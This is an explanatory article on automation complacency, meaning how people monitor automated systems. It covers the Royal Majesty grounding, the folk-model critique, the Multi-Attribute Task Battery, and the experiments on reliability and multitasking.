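# Multitasking and complacency in monitoring automated systems

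## What complacency means when a person monitors a machine

Automation complacency occurs when a person whose job is to watch an automated system watches it less than the job requires, and so misses its failures or notices them late. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, began writing about it around 1980, mostly with pilots in mind.

In a typical case, a volunteer in a simulated cockpit uses a joystick to hold a drifting aircraft on course, and every so often starts or stops a pump to keep the fuel tanks at the right level. A computer monitors the engine gauges and corrects any reading that goes out of range. It has caught every one so far, but she has instructions to step in if it misses one. Then a temperature reading goes out of range and the computer doesn't correct it. She is busy with a tank that is running low, and by the time she glances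 at the gauges, it is too late to respond. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used this kind of situation in their 1993 experiments, the best known in the field.

Engineers call her relation to the gauges supervisory control, in which a computer does the work from moment to moment while a human watches and takes over when it fails. The steering and the fuel are different because she handles those herself. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton borrow a definition of automation that fits the gauges well: a machine carrying out a function that a person used to carry out.

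Task load is what the situation demands of an operator, such as doing three jobs instead of one or correcting a joystick every second. Workload is the mental effort those demands require of that particular operator. The same three jobs give a test pilot and a first-year student the same task load but very different workloads. An experimenter can set task load directly, by adding a job, but can only estimate workload, usually from ratings or from bodily signals such as heart rate. These estimates often disagree, and *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) examines this problem.

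Reliability is the share of events that the automation handles correctly, so a gauge monitor that catches 19 faults in 20 has a reliability of 95%. The fault it misses is an automation failure. The human's detection rate is the share of these failures that she notices in time. If she does nothing about a hot engine because no warning came, she makes an omission error. She makes a commission error if she acts on wrong automated advice, for example by shutting down the left engine after the computer wrongly reports a fault in it.

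A missed fault does not by itself show that an operator was complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, uses a definition with three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, she monitors it less than some standard requires, and her performance observably suffers. An operator who checks the gauges every few seconds but fails to recognise a bad reading is not complacent, because she does not meet the second condition. Nor is an operator who ignores the gauges for half an hour in which nothing goes wrong, because her performance does not suffer. This second result is slightly odd, since she avoids the label only by luck. The definition also leaves open where the standard comes from, and people disagree about that.

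Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, described complacency in 1981 as a "low index of suspicion", a state of mind in which the operator does not expect trouble. This definition is difficult for experimenters to use because what an operator expects can differ from how much he checks. A pilot who expects nothing to go wrong may still run through every check because the procedure requires it, while a deeply suspicious pilot may skip checks because he is too busy. Parasuraman and Manzey's version leaves out the suspicion and keeps the behaviour, which an experimenter can count.

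Automation bias is the concept most closely related to complacency. It means relying on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, as when a doctor accepts a computer's suggested diagnosis without reading the test results that contradict it. The two concepts overlap. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias produces omission errors as well as commission errors, and both it and complacency depend heavily on where people direct their attention, so missing an engine fault could reasonably be attributed to either.

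Trust is easier to separate from complacency because it is an attitude. An operator who distrusts the gauge monitor may still rely on it for a minute because a fuel tank is about to run dry. Distraction can occur without automation, as when a driver in a thirty-year-old car reads a text message and runs a red light.

### An early study that found little harm

In the late 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning computer aids that would gradually turn air traffic controllers into monitors of a largely automatic system. Its researchers wanted to know whether controllers would still catch what the computer missed. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) sat forty students in front of a simulated radar screen for two hours each. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each aircraft labeled with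 its altitude and speed. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant continually comparing altitudes.

Half the students had a computer aid that flagged such pairs. The experimenters warned them that it would miss a few, and that catching those was an important part of the job. It missed two of the 24 pairs in a session, one about 15 minutes in and the other near the end, so it was about 92% reliable. The other twenty students saw the same traffic with no aid.

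Thackray and Touchstone expected the aided students to lean on the computer and do worse on the two missed pairs, more so towards the end. Here is what they found for those two events:

| Group | Early event: detected | Early event: average time | Late event: detected | Late event: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 20 of 20 | 28.2 s | 15 of 20 | 26.0 s |
| Without the aid | 20 of 20 | 14.1 s | 16 of 20 | 23.9 s |

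The aided group caught 35 of 40 events and the unaided group caught 36, so the aid made little difference to detections. But the aided students took twice as long as the unaided students to catch the early event, a statistically significant difference. On the late event, the difference was not significant. The aided students' times had barely changed, but the unaided students had become almost as slow after nearly two hours of comparing altitudes.

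Thackray and Touchstone attributed their result to motivation. The students knew they were the backup and seem to have taken the role seriously, and two hours is short compared with a working life. They also cautioned that real systems would fail far less often than theirs did.

Another explanation, which became the important one, is that the students had almost nothing else to do. Their only other duty was to watch for three Xs in place of an altitude, the sign of a broken transponder, and the Xs appeared in text blocks they already had to read. They didn't have to steer or pump fuel, so any attention the aid freed probably went mostly back to the radar screen, where it would help them catch the aid's mistakes. If this is right, the harm should appear when other work competes for the same eyes and hands, which the 1993 experiments were designed to test.

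The 1989 study could only suggest a role for competing tasks, because it had no condition with more tasks and its forty events per group were too few to rule out a loss of ten percentage points. By 2010 there was enough evidence for Parasuraman and Manzey to write in their summary that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

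Outside the laboratory, people usually discuss complacency after an accident. On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

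About 52 minutes out of port, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading without accounting for wind or current. The receiver was in a chart room behind the main console, where it chirped for one second and displayed two small codes, SOL and DR. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it kept steering by estimates that slowly drifted from the ship's true position. According to the NTSB, the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours.

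Every hour the officer on watch checked the ship's position by plotting it on a chart, but he took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot was bound to agree with it. The ship also carried Loran-C, an independent system based on radio stations ashore, which showed the correct position at the grounding site. Two of the officers said they compared the systems from time to time, but the investigators concluded that nobody was doing so deliberately.

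Instead the officers seem to have relied on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate differed by more than 200 metres. With the GPS on dead reckoning, both figures came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound.

There were plainer signs closer to land. The chief officer assumed a radar echo was the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, though he had not seen the buoy. On the next watch, lookouts reported red lights to the second officer, who did nothing. He later told the master that he had sighted the next buoy when he had not. When a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, he again did nothing.

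The NTSB called the officers' conduct "overreliance" and listed it as a cause alongside the cruise line's failure to train them, defects in the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's inaction. It cited the 1993 complacency experiments as evidence that people monitor automation poorly. The three-part definition appears to fit. The officers were supervising an automatic system, they fell short of a standard (good seamanship calls for at least two independent sources of position), and the ship hit a shoal.

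An accident report cannot prove that complacency was the reason. Nobody recorded how often the officers looked at the GPS display. The investigators wrote only that the officers "may have believed" a second source unnecessary after three and a half years of good service. The codes SOL and DR had also appeared during earlier spells of bad GPS data, so the officers may have learned to ignore them. There was no comparison voyage with a louder alarm or without the autopilot, as an experiment would require, and no inquiry examined officers who kept watch in the same way and reached Boston safely.

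The case is also a poor illustration of multitasking. The NTSB noted that the autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual about operators who have little to do. *On Your Watch*, an article about automation on ships' bridges, explains the accident differently, as a series of misunderstandings between people and machines that began with a small trigger and grew unnoticed. Both readings fit the facts, and a single accident is unlikely to show which is right.

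### The objection that complacency is a folk label

Some human factors researchers think the word "complacency" explains nothing. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argued that folk models substitute one label for another ("he was complacent" for "he did not check") without breaking the phenomenon into measurable parts, that they cannot be falsified, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

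The second complaint, which is the serious one, is that the reasoning is circular, as the psychologist John Flach had pointed out in 1995. An officer is said to have lost situation awareness, meaning his grasp of what was going on around him, because he was complacent, but the evidence for his complacency is that he lost situation awareness. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, made this argument against the model in Parasuraman and Manzey's review. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, extended the criticism to a whole way of thinking in their field, which in their view reduces people to components of a work system.

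In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the folk-model paper and to Dekker and Woods's *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), which attacked dividing work by listing what people do better and what machines do better. They defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that a large body of experiments supports each one, and that researchers can measure it through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings. They also maintained that the concepts are falsifiable and distinct from performance. The distinction from performance matters most for the circular reasoning Flach described, because the reasoning is circular only if the bad outcome is the sole evidence for the state of mind.

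The reply is good for the three concepts it defends, but complacency, the main target of the 2004 criticism, is not one of them. The 2010 definition does more to defend complacency because it makes claims about it testable. Suppose an experimenter decides in advance how often a volunteer in the cockpit should look at the gauges, counts how often she does, and separately records whether she catches the fault. The claim that she missed the fault because she looked too seldom can then turn out to be false, since she may have been looking straight at it.

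Some work has also addressed the first complaint. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation, built from networks of simple connected units, that reproduces the basic decline in monitoring under automation. It also reproduces the effects of task complexity, variable reliability and occasionally returning control to the operator. The simulation offers more than a new label, but the paper uses "complacency" as the name for the decline in monitoring performance, so any explanation of the decline has to come from how the network works.

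Flach's objection that the reasoning is circular still holds when nobody measured where the operator was looking, which must be true of most accidents, including the *Royal Majesty*'s. Dekker sees a practical danger and describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. He points out that after any accident it is easy to find something the operator did not know at the time, and an operator who faces that charge has very little defense.

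## The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 experiments simulated a cockpit with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a computer program that puts several simplified flying tasks on one screen. The program came from NASA's Langley Research Center. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) describes a set of tasks that resemble a flight crew's work but don't require pilot training.

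The first task is system monitoring. The participant watches two lights and four vertical gauges, and presses a key if the green light goes out or the red one comes on. The pointers on the gauges wander around the middle of the scale. Now and then one starts to wander around a point that is too high or too low, and the participant must press the key for that gauge. A faulty gauge is probably harder to notice than a change in a light, because all four pointers are always moving.

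In the tracking task, a green circle drifts away from the centre of a window and the participant uses a joystick to bring it back. This needs almost constant attention.

Fuel management is slower and takes more planning. Two main tanks each lose 800 units of fuel a minute, and the operator has to hold both near 2,500 units by switching eight pumps on and off. With the pumps off, a tank at that level would empty in a little over three minutes. Each main tank has a pump from a supply that never runs out, but that pump delivers only 600 units a minute, so she must also draw on two smaller tanks and keep those filled. Pumps sometimes fail, and a recovered pump stays off until she turns it on again.

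The last task is radio communication. The participant wears headphones and hears instructions to change a radio frequency, each beginning with an aircraft's call sign. She follows the ones for her own aircraft, NGT504, and ignores the others. The program can also freeze the screen and show six scales for rating her workload, including mental demand and frustration.

### How researchers make the automation fail

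NASA's original program could automate the tracking and fuel tasks but not the gauges, so it could not produce the situation that complacency researchers wanted to study. Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, rewrote it so that the computer could also monitor the gauges, with a script that set in advance which faults it would miss. They left the radio task out of their first experiment because they did not yet have the hardware. In a second report under the same title, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) used the new program in an early complacency experiment with 24 adults.

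When a gauge goes wrong and the automation is working, a red warning light comes on and the pointer returns to normal after four seconds. The delay lets the participant see that the computer has dealt with the fault, and her keys do nothing during this time. When the automation fails, the green "OK" light stays on, as it does when nothing is wrong, and only the pointer is out of place. She has ten seconds from the start of the fault to press the right key. If she does, the pointer jumps back to the centre and holds still for a moment. Otherwise, the program corrects the gauge anyway.

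Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, giving each equal attention. The experimenters then told them to focus on the tracking and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, but warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Given these instructions, a participant could reasonably wonder how often to check the gauges, which makes it harder to say what standard a complacent participant failed to meet.

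The revised program also has a milder form of imperfect automation, which corrects every fault but sometimes takes ten seconds instead of four. The experimenter later asks participants how many slow corrections they noticed. This roughly measures how closely they supervised the automation without requiring them to intervene, though their answers depend on memory.

### Scoring

Researchers use the key presses recorded by the program to calculate the detection rate, the number of false alarms and the average reaction time, which covers only the failures that a participant caught. A participant who would have noticed a fault after 12 seconds is counted as having missed it, so her average can be short even when she rarely checks the gauges.

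In the experiment with 24 adults, each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge malfunctions. At the higher of two reliability settings, the automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) and left two for the participant, so her detection rate for one block could only be 0, 50 or 100%. A participant with a 75% chance of catching any given failure, independently of the others, would score 100% in about 56% of blocks, 50% in about 38% and zero in about 6%, without any change in how she monitors. Over ten such blocks she would face 20 failures, and chance alone could still easily move her score by ten percentage points in either direction. At the lower setting, the automation caught 9 of 16 (56.25%) and left seven failures per block, each of which changed the block's detection rate by about 14 percentage points.

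For this reason a single person's score in a single block means very little, and researchers average over blocks and people. They sometimes also report the share of malfunctions that the person and the computer caught between them, which stays high even when the person does badly. If she misses both failures, they have still caught 87.5% of the malfunctions, and if she catches one they have caught about 94%.

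Tracking error measures how far the circle strays from the centre. The program samples its position ten times a second and calculates

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^2 + (K y_i)^2\right)}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre in sample $i$, $N$ is the number of samples, and $K$ converts vertical screen units into horizontal ones. RMS stands for root mean square. A circle that stays 50 pixels from the centre has an error of 50. One that spends half its time at the centre and half of it 100 pixels away has an error of about 71, because squaring gives large excursions extra weight.

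Researchers score fuel management the same way, by the difference between each main tank's level and 2,500 units. They need both scores because a participant who misses gauge faults may be steering better in exchange. The fuel score is noisy. When Parasuraman and colleagues tested eight students on every combination of the three tasks, the students' fuel scores differed so much that the effect of adding tasks was not statistically significant. The task allows many strategies, and the experimenters had no good way to tell which one a student was using.

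### Versions of the battery

Several groups have rebuilt the program since 1992, and not every version suits research on complacency. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) compared most of these versions when they introduced the Army's own in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*.

| Version | Tasks the computer can perform | Can researchers vary its reliability? |
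|---|---|---|
| NASA original, 1992 | Tracking, fuel | No |
| Revision for the complacency experiments, 1992 | Tracking, gauges, fuel | Yes, for gauges and fuel |
| US Air Force (AF-MATB), 2010 | All four, after a later update | Yes |
| NASA's MATB-II, 2011 | Tracking (accounts differ) | No |
| OpenMATB, 2020 | All four | Not in the basic version |
| US Army, 2024 | All four | Yes, but see below |

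Vogl and colleagues wrote that MATB-II automates only the tracking task, but NASA's *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)* page states that the component tasks can be automated or manual. Vogl and colleagues are probably right about the program as released, since *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) had to modify MATB-II to automate each task separately.

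OpenMATB is free software written in Python, so researchers can add unreliable automation to it. The program can also give participants feedback on their performance. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) used OpenMATB with 72 undergraduates. A green border appeared after a timely response to a gauge or light, and a red one after a late or missed response. This feedback would be ill-suited to a complacency experiment, because every red border reminds the participant to check more often.

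The Army version has a larger problem for this purpose, which is that "reliability" means something different in it. Its monitoring task uses four lights in place of the gauges, and the automation responds to every light. Lowering the reliability setting only makes it slower, by the formula

$$\text{delay} = \text{time limit} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{reliability}}{100}\right)$$

With a ten-second limit and a reliability of 75, the computer turns off each light after 2.5 seconds. It never misses one, so a person has no missed faults to find. A researcher who set the reliability to 87.5 to try to repeat the 1992 experiment would get automation that handled all 16 malfunctions, each after 1.25 seconds. The Army version is better suited to studying when people hand tasks over, since it can take over a task automatically when performance drops.

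These differences also make results hard to combine. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a 2024 systematic review, included only 19 studies that compared high and low workload on the battery. The studies were too few, and their measures too different, to pool statistically.

### How well the battery represents real work

The battery meets two of its designers' goals. First, people learn most of it quickly. After some initial practice, 12 volunteers did not improve significantly at the revised tracking task over three five-minute blocks. Fuel management takes longer to learn, and the eight students were still improving at it well into their session. Second, the battery is sensitive to task load. Without automation, adding either tracking or fuel management slowed the students' responses to gauge faults by about a second and a half, and adding the other task slowed them by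 roughly as much again.

The battery's failure rate is much less realistic. Sixteen malfunctions in ten minutes is one every 38 seconds, and even at the higher reliability setting the automation fails once every five minutes on average. Other studies use much higher event rates. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), participants faced five monitoring events a minute under normal load and 15 under overload. By comparison, the GPS on the *Royal Majesty* had worked well for years. People who see a failure every few minutes have a good reason to keep looking, so results from the battery may overstate how often people check a machine that almost never fails.

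The lack of consequences could have the opposite effect. In the standard battery, no engine overheats when a participant misses a fault, and the gauge soon returns to normal. A drifting circle, however, stays in plain view until she corrects it. She may neglect the gauges in the laboratory for reasons that would not apply in an aircraft.

Some researchers have tried penalizing errors. Participants in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) were told that they would lose money for every second that a gauge, light, tank, radio or the tracking target was out of its normal state. Novstrup, Tynan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing a Piloting Task Simulator with Real-time Performance Feedback*, added electric shocks as a punishment. A small fine or a shock is still very different from an engine failure, but it gives participants some reason to care about the gauges.

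Another way to test the battery is to check whether people who do well on it also do well at a more realistic job. *Military experience predicts military multitasking better than laboratory measures in officer cadets* (Hilla, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, with 40 cadets recruited and data analysed from the 36 who finished. The cadets performed the four OpenMATB tasks separately and then all together. On another day they lay on a ledge and fired an air-powered rifle at a grid of nine cells. A tablet showed which cells were targets, and a voice or tone told them whether to shoot. In the multitasking part they also solved arithmetic problems and memorised radio messages.

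The battery did not predict how well the cadets multitasked in the military exercise. Their combined scores on the four tasks had a correlation of -0.20 with military multitasking, and a measure of how much their performance dropped when they combined the tasks had a correlation of -0.12. Neither was strong enough to be evidence of a link. Length of military service was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.36, but it accounted for only about 13% of the variation in the cadets' military multitasking. An earlier study of 25 cadets by the same group had found that MATB scores predicted military performance. Hilla and colleagues suspect that the earlier result was due to chance, or that the results differed because the new shooting task was closer to what the cadets had already trained for.

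The military measure itself is open to some doubt. The cadets shot better when they also had to handle arithmetic and radio messages than when they only had to shoot, probably because the multitasking part came second and they were improving with practice. Their scores may therefore reflect how quickly they got used to the exercise as much as how well they multitask. The sample was also only large enough to detect a fairly strong correlation, of about 0.4, so the study could have missed a weaker one.

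Even taken at face value, the result is mainly a reason not to use MATB scores to select people for military jobs. Complacency experiments compare groups of people who do the same tasks under different conditions, and these comparisons can be sound even if individuals' scores do not predict their performance elsewhere. The cadets also did the battery's tasks themselves, with no automation to supervise, so the study could not show whether people who miss automation failures on the battery also miss them at work.

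## Missed failures with several tasks and with one

The best-known evidence that competing tasks make people miss automation failures comes from two experiments on the battery, with 40 participants in all, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In the first, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the computer handled the gauges. In the second, the gauges were the only task. The 1992 Navy report on 24 adults seems to describe the first experiment, which would leave 16 participants for the second.

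In the Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues started from what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment, rather than from multitasking. A person forms an attitude to a device when she first encounters it, and the attitude becomes harder to change if the device behaves the same way every time. They reasoned that people would settle into a fixed view of how good the automation was if its failure rate was steady, and would stay more alert if the rate changed.

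### Constant and variable reliability

Each participant in the multitask experiment worked for four 30-minute sessions, divided into twelve ten-minute blocks with 16 gauge malfunctions in each. In the constant-reliability group, the computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. For the last two blocks, the experimenters shut the automation off to imitate a catastrophic failure, and participants had to find all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves.

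People whose automation varied in reliability detected 82% of its failures, while people whose automation had constant reliability detected 33%. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did in each of the eleven that followed. After the fourth block, the variable-reliability group was detecting more than 80% of failures.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the two reliability levels as 88% and 52%. The 52% is probably an error. Each block had 16 malfunctions, so the computer would score 50% by catching eight and 56.25% by catching nine. The Navy report gives the number caught as nine.

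Parasuraman and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap. The two groups had been equally good at spotting faults by hand during practice. Their reaction times were similar, so the variable group was not more accurate because it responded more slowly. It had not neglected the other tasks either, since the groups' tracking and fuel scores did not differ significantly, although the fuel score is noisy and a small drop in it could have gone undetected.

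The number of failures did not seem to explain the gap either. Over the ten blocks before the shut-off, each person met 20 automation failures with constant high reliability, 45 with variable reliability, or 70 with constant low reliability. Those who met 70 did not differ significantly from those who met 20, although they should have done best if meeting more failures made people better at catching them. The experimenters found this somewhat surprising. There were probably only about six people at each constant level, though, so a fairly large difference could have escaped notice.

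The last two blocks are the most persuasive part of the experiment. With the automation off, both groups had the same three tasks and the same number of faults. The constant group improved but still caught significantly fewer faults than the variable group. Task load can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both groups. Whatever habits the constant group had formed with the automation seem to have persisted after it was turned off, at least for the remaining 20 minutes.

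Human and computer together also did better under variable reliability, according to an estimate from average detection rates that assumes those rates held at both reliability levels. The computer in the variable condition caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, and a person who caught 82% of the rest would bring the total to about 95%. A computer that always caught 87.5%, paired with a person who caught a third of the rest, would reach only about 92%. With the less reliable constant automation, the total would be about 71%. Less reliable automation could therefore slightly outperform more reliable automation if the person monitoring it were more attentive. This would not hold for automation that almost never failed, because the person would have very little left to catch.

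### Moving the gauges

On the standard screen, the tracking window is near the middle and the gauges are off to one side. A participant who is busy steering might therefore miss a pointer just because it is in her peripheral vision, in which case a better layout might fix the problem.

Singh (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested this by putting the gauges in the centre. Twelve non-pilots did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand in four 30-minute sessions over two days. The automation was always 87.5% reliable for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. Singh again found poor monitoring only when reliability was constant, and no sign that people were trading one task off against another.

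The study had no group with the gauges at the side, so the conclusion that moving them didn't help depends on a comparison with the earlier experiments. Six people per group is also too few to rule out a modest benefit. But if poor placement had been the main cause, the people whose automation had constant reliability should have caught many more failures once the gauges were in front of them.

### One task instead of three

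When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, people caught nearly every automation failure, and constant reliability no longer made them miss more. People who are busy with other tasks can miss two failures in three when the automation's reliability stays constant.

Most writers who say that complacency depends on multitasking have this result in mind. It fits Thackray and Touchstone's 1989 study, in which students with a computer aid and very little other work caught about as many aircraft conflicts as students without the aid.

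In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a session. Most of the people whose only task was monitoring caught the failure, but only about half of those with several tasks did. This study addresses the objections that automation which fails every few minutes is unrealistic, and that people with only one task might do well because frequent failures keep them interested.

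A single failure is more realistic but a much coarser measure. Each participant either catches or misses one failure per session, so the result shows how many people noticed it but not how reliably any one of them would. Half of the multitask group may have checked the gauges regularly while the other half ignored them, or everyone may have checked about equally often and had an even chance of looking at the right moment.

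### Complacency and the ordinary cost of doing two things at once

People do worse at most tasks when they do others at the same time, with or without automation. Before they studied complacency, Parasuraman and colleagues measured this effect by testing eight students on the battery without automation. The students identified close to 100% of gauge faults when that was their only task, and more than 93% when they had one other task. With all three tasks, they identified fewer faults, though the drop was not statistically significant, and they were clearly slower.

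So if busy people miss more automation failures than people with one task, the difference need not all be complacency. Let $D$ stand for the detection rate, with labels for how the person monitors (by hand or with automation) and how many tasks she has. The drop that most writers quote breaks down like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{\text{auto, one}} - D_{\text{auto, several}} ={}& (D_{\text{auto, one}} - D_{\text{hand, one}}) \\
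&+ (D_{\text{hand, one}} - D_{\text{hand, several}}) \\
&+ (D_{\text{hand, several}} - D_{\text{auto, several}})
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line on the right is close to zero on the battery, because people with one task catch nearly everything with or without automation. The middle line shows how much multitasking ordinarily impairs monitoring. Only the bottom line, which compares automated with manual monitoring under the same load, measures what the automation adds. To isolate complacency, an experimenter therefore needs a group that does all the same tasks and monitors the gauges by hand.

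The 1993 experiments came close to having one. Participants did all three tasks by hand during practice, and their detection rates were high. But the practice was short and always came first, and the experimenters told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks only afterwards. Some of the drop in detection between practice and the experiment may have happened because participants followed that instruction.

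That criticism does not apply to the difference between 82% and 33%, because both groups had the same tasks and instructions and were therefore subject to the same ordinary effects of multitasking. The comparison therefore shows that the behaviour of the automation changed how well people monitored it. It cannot show the full effect of having automation, because both groups had it. If the variable group was also somewhat complacent, the full effect is larger than 49 percentage points.

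May and colleagues (1993) compared automated with manual monitoring and varied the automation's reliability. People caught more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but even at the lowest reliability tested, they did worse than people who monitored by hand.

A later experiment from Berlin also had a manual group and provides enough data to estimate the size of each part. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, gave 65 engineering students the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks for three ten-minute blocks and told them that the tasks were equally important. One group of 13 watched the gauges unaided. The other four had an alarm that lit up when it detected a fault, with a reliability between 68.75% and 93.75%. The alarm did less than the automation in the 1993 experiments, because students still had to work out which gauge was wrong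 and press its key.

The unaided group detected 73% of all faults. An earlier paper on the same experiment, by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, reports how many of the alarm's misses the students caught:

| Reliability of the alarm | Faults missed by the alarm, per person per block | Share of those that students caught |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 16 (all faults) | 73% |
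| 68.75% | 5 | 75% |
| 75% | 4 | 71% |
| 87.5% | 2 | 58% |
| 93.75% | 1 | 51% |

Students with the two less reliable alarms did about as well as those without an alarm. With the most reliable alarm, the detection rate was 22 points lower than without one. If people who only watch the gauges catch nearly 100% of failures, as the eight students did, then multitasking alone lowered the detection rate in Berlin by about 27 points, and more than half of the total drop would have happened without any automation.

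This estimate is rough because its starting point comes from another study and the differences among the four alarm groups were not statistically significant. The most reliable alarm missed only 39 faults across all 13 students and all three blocks. The students caught 20 of them, and with so few events, chance alone could easily move the catch rate by eight points. The true gap may be much smaller than the one between 73% and 51%, or somewhat larger.

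Every group with an alarm did significantly better than the students without one. Together, students and alarm caught between 91% and 96% of the faults, depending on the alarm's reliability. A student working by hand missed about four faults per block, while a student and the best alarm together missed fewer than one. Complacency in this case would mean that the alarm helped less than it could have.

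The different comparisons tend to get run together in summaries of this research, so it is worth setting them side by side:

| Comparison | What a difference measures | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Several tasks or one, monitoring by hand | The ordinary cost of multitasking | Parasuraman and colleagues, 1992 |
| Several tasks or one, with automation | That cost plus any complacency | Parasuraman and colleagues, 1993; Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996 |
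| Automation or none, with the same tasks | What automation adds | May and colleagues, 1993; Onnasch and colleagues, 2014; Thackray and Touchstone, 1989, with very little other work |
| Constant or variable reliability, with the same tasks | Whether steady automation makes people check less well | Parasuraman and colleagues, 1993; Singh, 1997 |

Even the comparison between monitoring with and without automation has a weakness. A person who monitors by hand has 16 faults to find in ten minutes, while a person with good automation may have only one or two. People are generally worse at spotting rare events than common ones, so some of what looks like complacency could be an effect of rarity. The 1993 participants did about equally badly with two failures per block and with seven, which counts against this explanation. But May's finding that people caught more failures when there were more of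 them supports it, as does the trend in Berlin.

### Very reliable automation

Real automation is usually far more than 87.5% reliable. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several automated displays for failures. Onnasch and colleagues report reliabilities of 87%, 98% and 99.7%, and three sessions of about 100 minutes each. The automation mishandles about one event in eight at 87% reliability and about one in 330 at 99.7%.

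People monitored less well as the automation became more reliable, and Bailey and Scerbo described the decline at realistic levels of reliability as severe. People also monitored less well when the displays took more thought to check. Bailey and Scerbo also gave people a single failure to catch over the three sessions, much as Molloy and Parasuraman had done within one session.

Onnasch and colleagues wrote that time on the task had no effect in Bailey and Scerbo's work, but Bailey and Scerbo reported that monitoring declined as people gained experience with the system. Bailey and Scerbo's own account should probably carry more weight. It is also more worrying, because three sessions of this length add up to only about five hours of experience.

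These studies confirm that busy people monitor reliable automation badly, and people often cite them as a replication of the 1993 result. But everyone in them had the manual flying task, so they don't show how the same people would have done if they had only monitored the displays.

In these studies, as reliability went up, people trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) is a dissertation that appears to cover the same two studies. It adds that people who reported trusting automation more, having more confidence in it and using it more often were poorer monitors overall.

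The data fit a causal chain in which people come to trust reliable automation and therefore stop checking it, but they do not establish it. Higher reliability could separately raise trust and, by making failures rare, lower detection. Poor monitoring could also produce high trust, because people who seldom check the displays will miss failures and so have little reason to doubt the automation. To test whether trust affects monitoring, an experimenter would have to change people's trust while holding reliability fixed, for instance by telling two groups different things about the same system, and then see whether their monitoring changed.

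### The first failure

Some researchers have proposed a first-failure effect. In their account, after the automation has worked without fault for a long time, the operator has no reason to expect trouble, so she misses the first failure or reacts to it slowly. Once she has seen it fail, she watches it more closely and catches later failures more easily. The evidence for this effect is mixed.

Thackray and Touchstone's results are mixed evidence for a first-failure effect. Their aided students were slower than the unaided ones to notice the first conflict that the computer missed, but not the second, which is consistent with such an effect. However, the difference disappeared only because the unaided students had slowed down, and fewer of the aided students caught the second conflict than the first, when a first-failure effect should have led more of them to catch it.

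The 1993 experiment is even harder to reconcile with a strong version of the idea that one failure puts people on their guard. Participants with constant-reliability automation had the chance to see between 20 and 70 failures before the shut-off, and they went on missing most of them. If the first failure did make them more careful, the effect must have worn off quickly. It's also possible that many of them never noticed the early failures. The battery doesn't indicate when a fault has been missed, so a participant who was looking elsewhere would not find out about it and could not learn from it.

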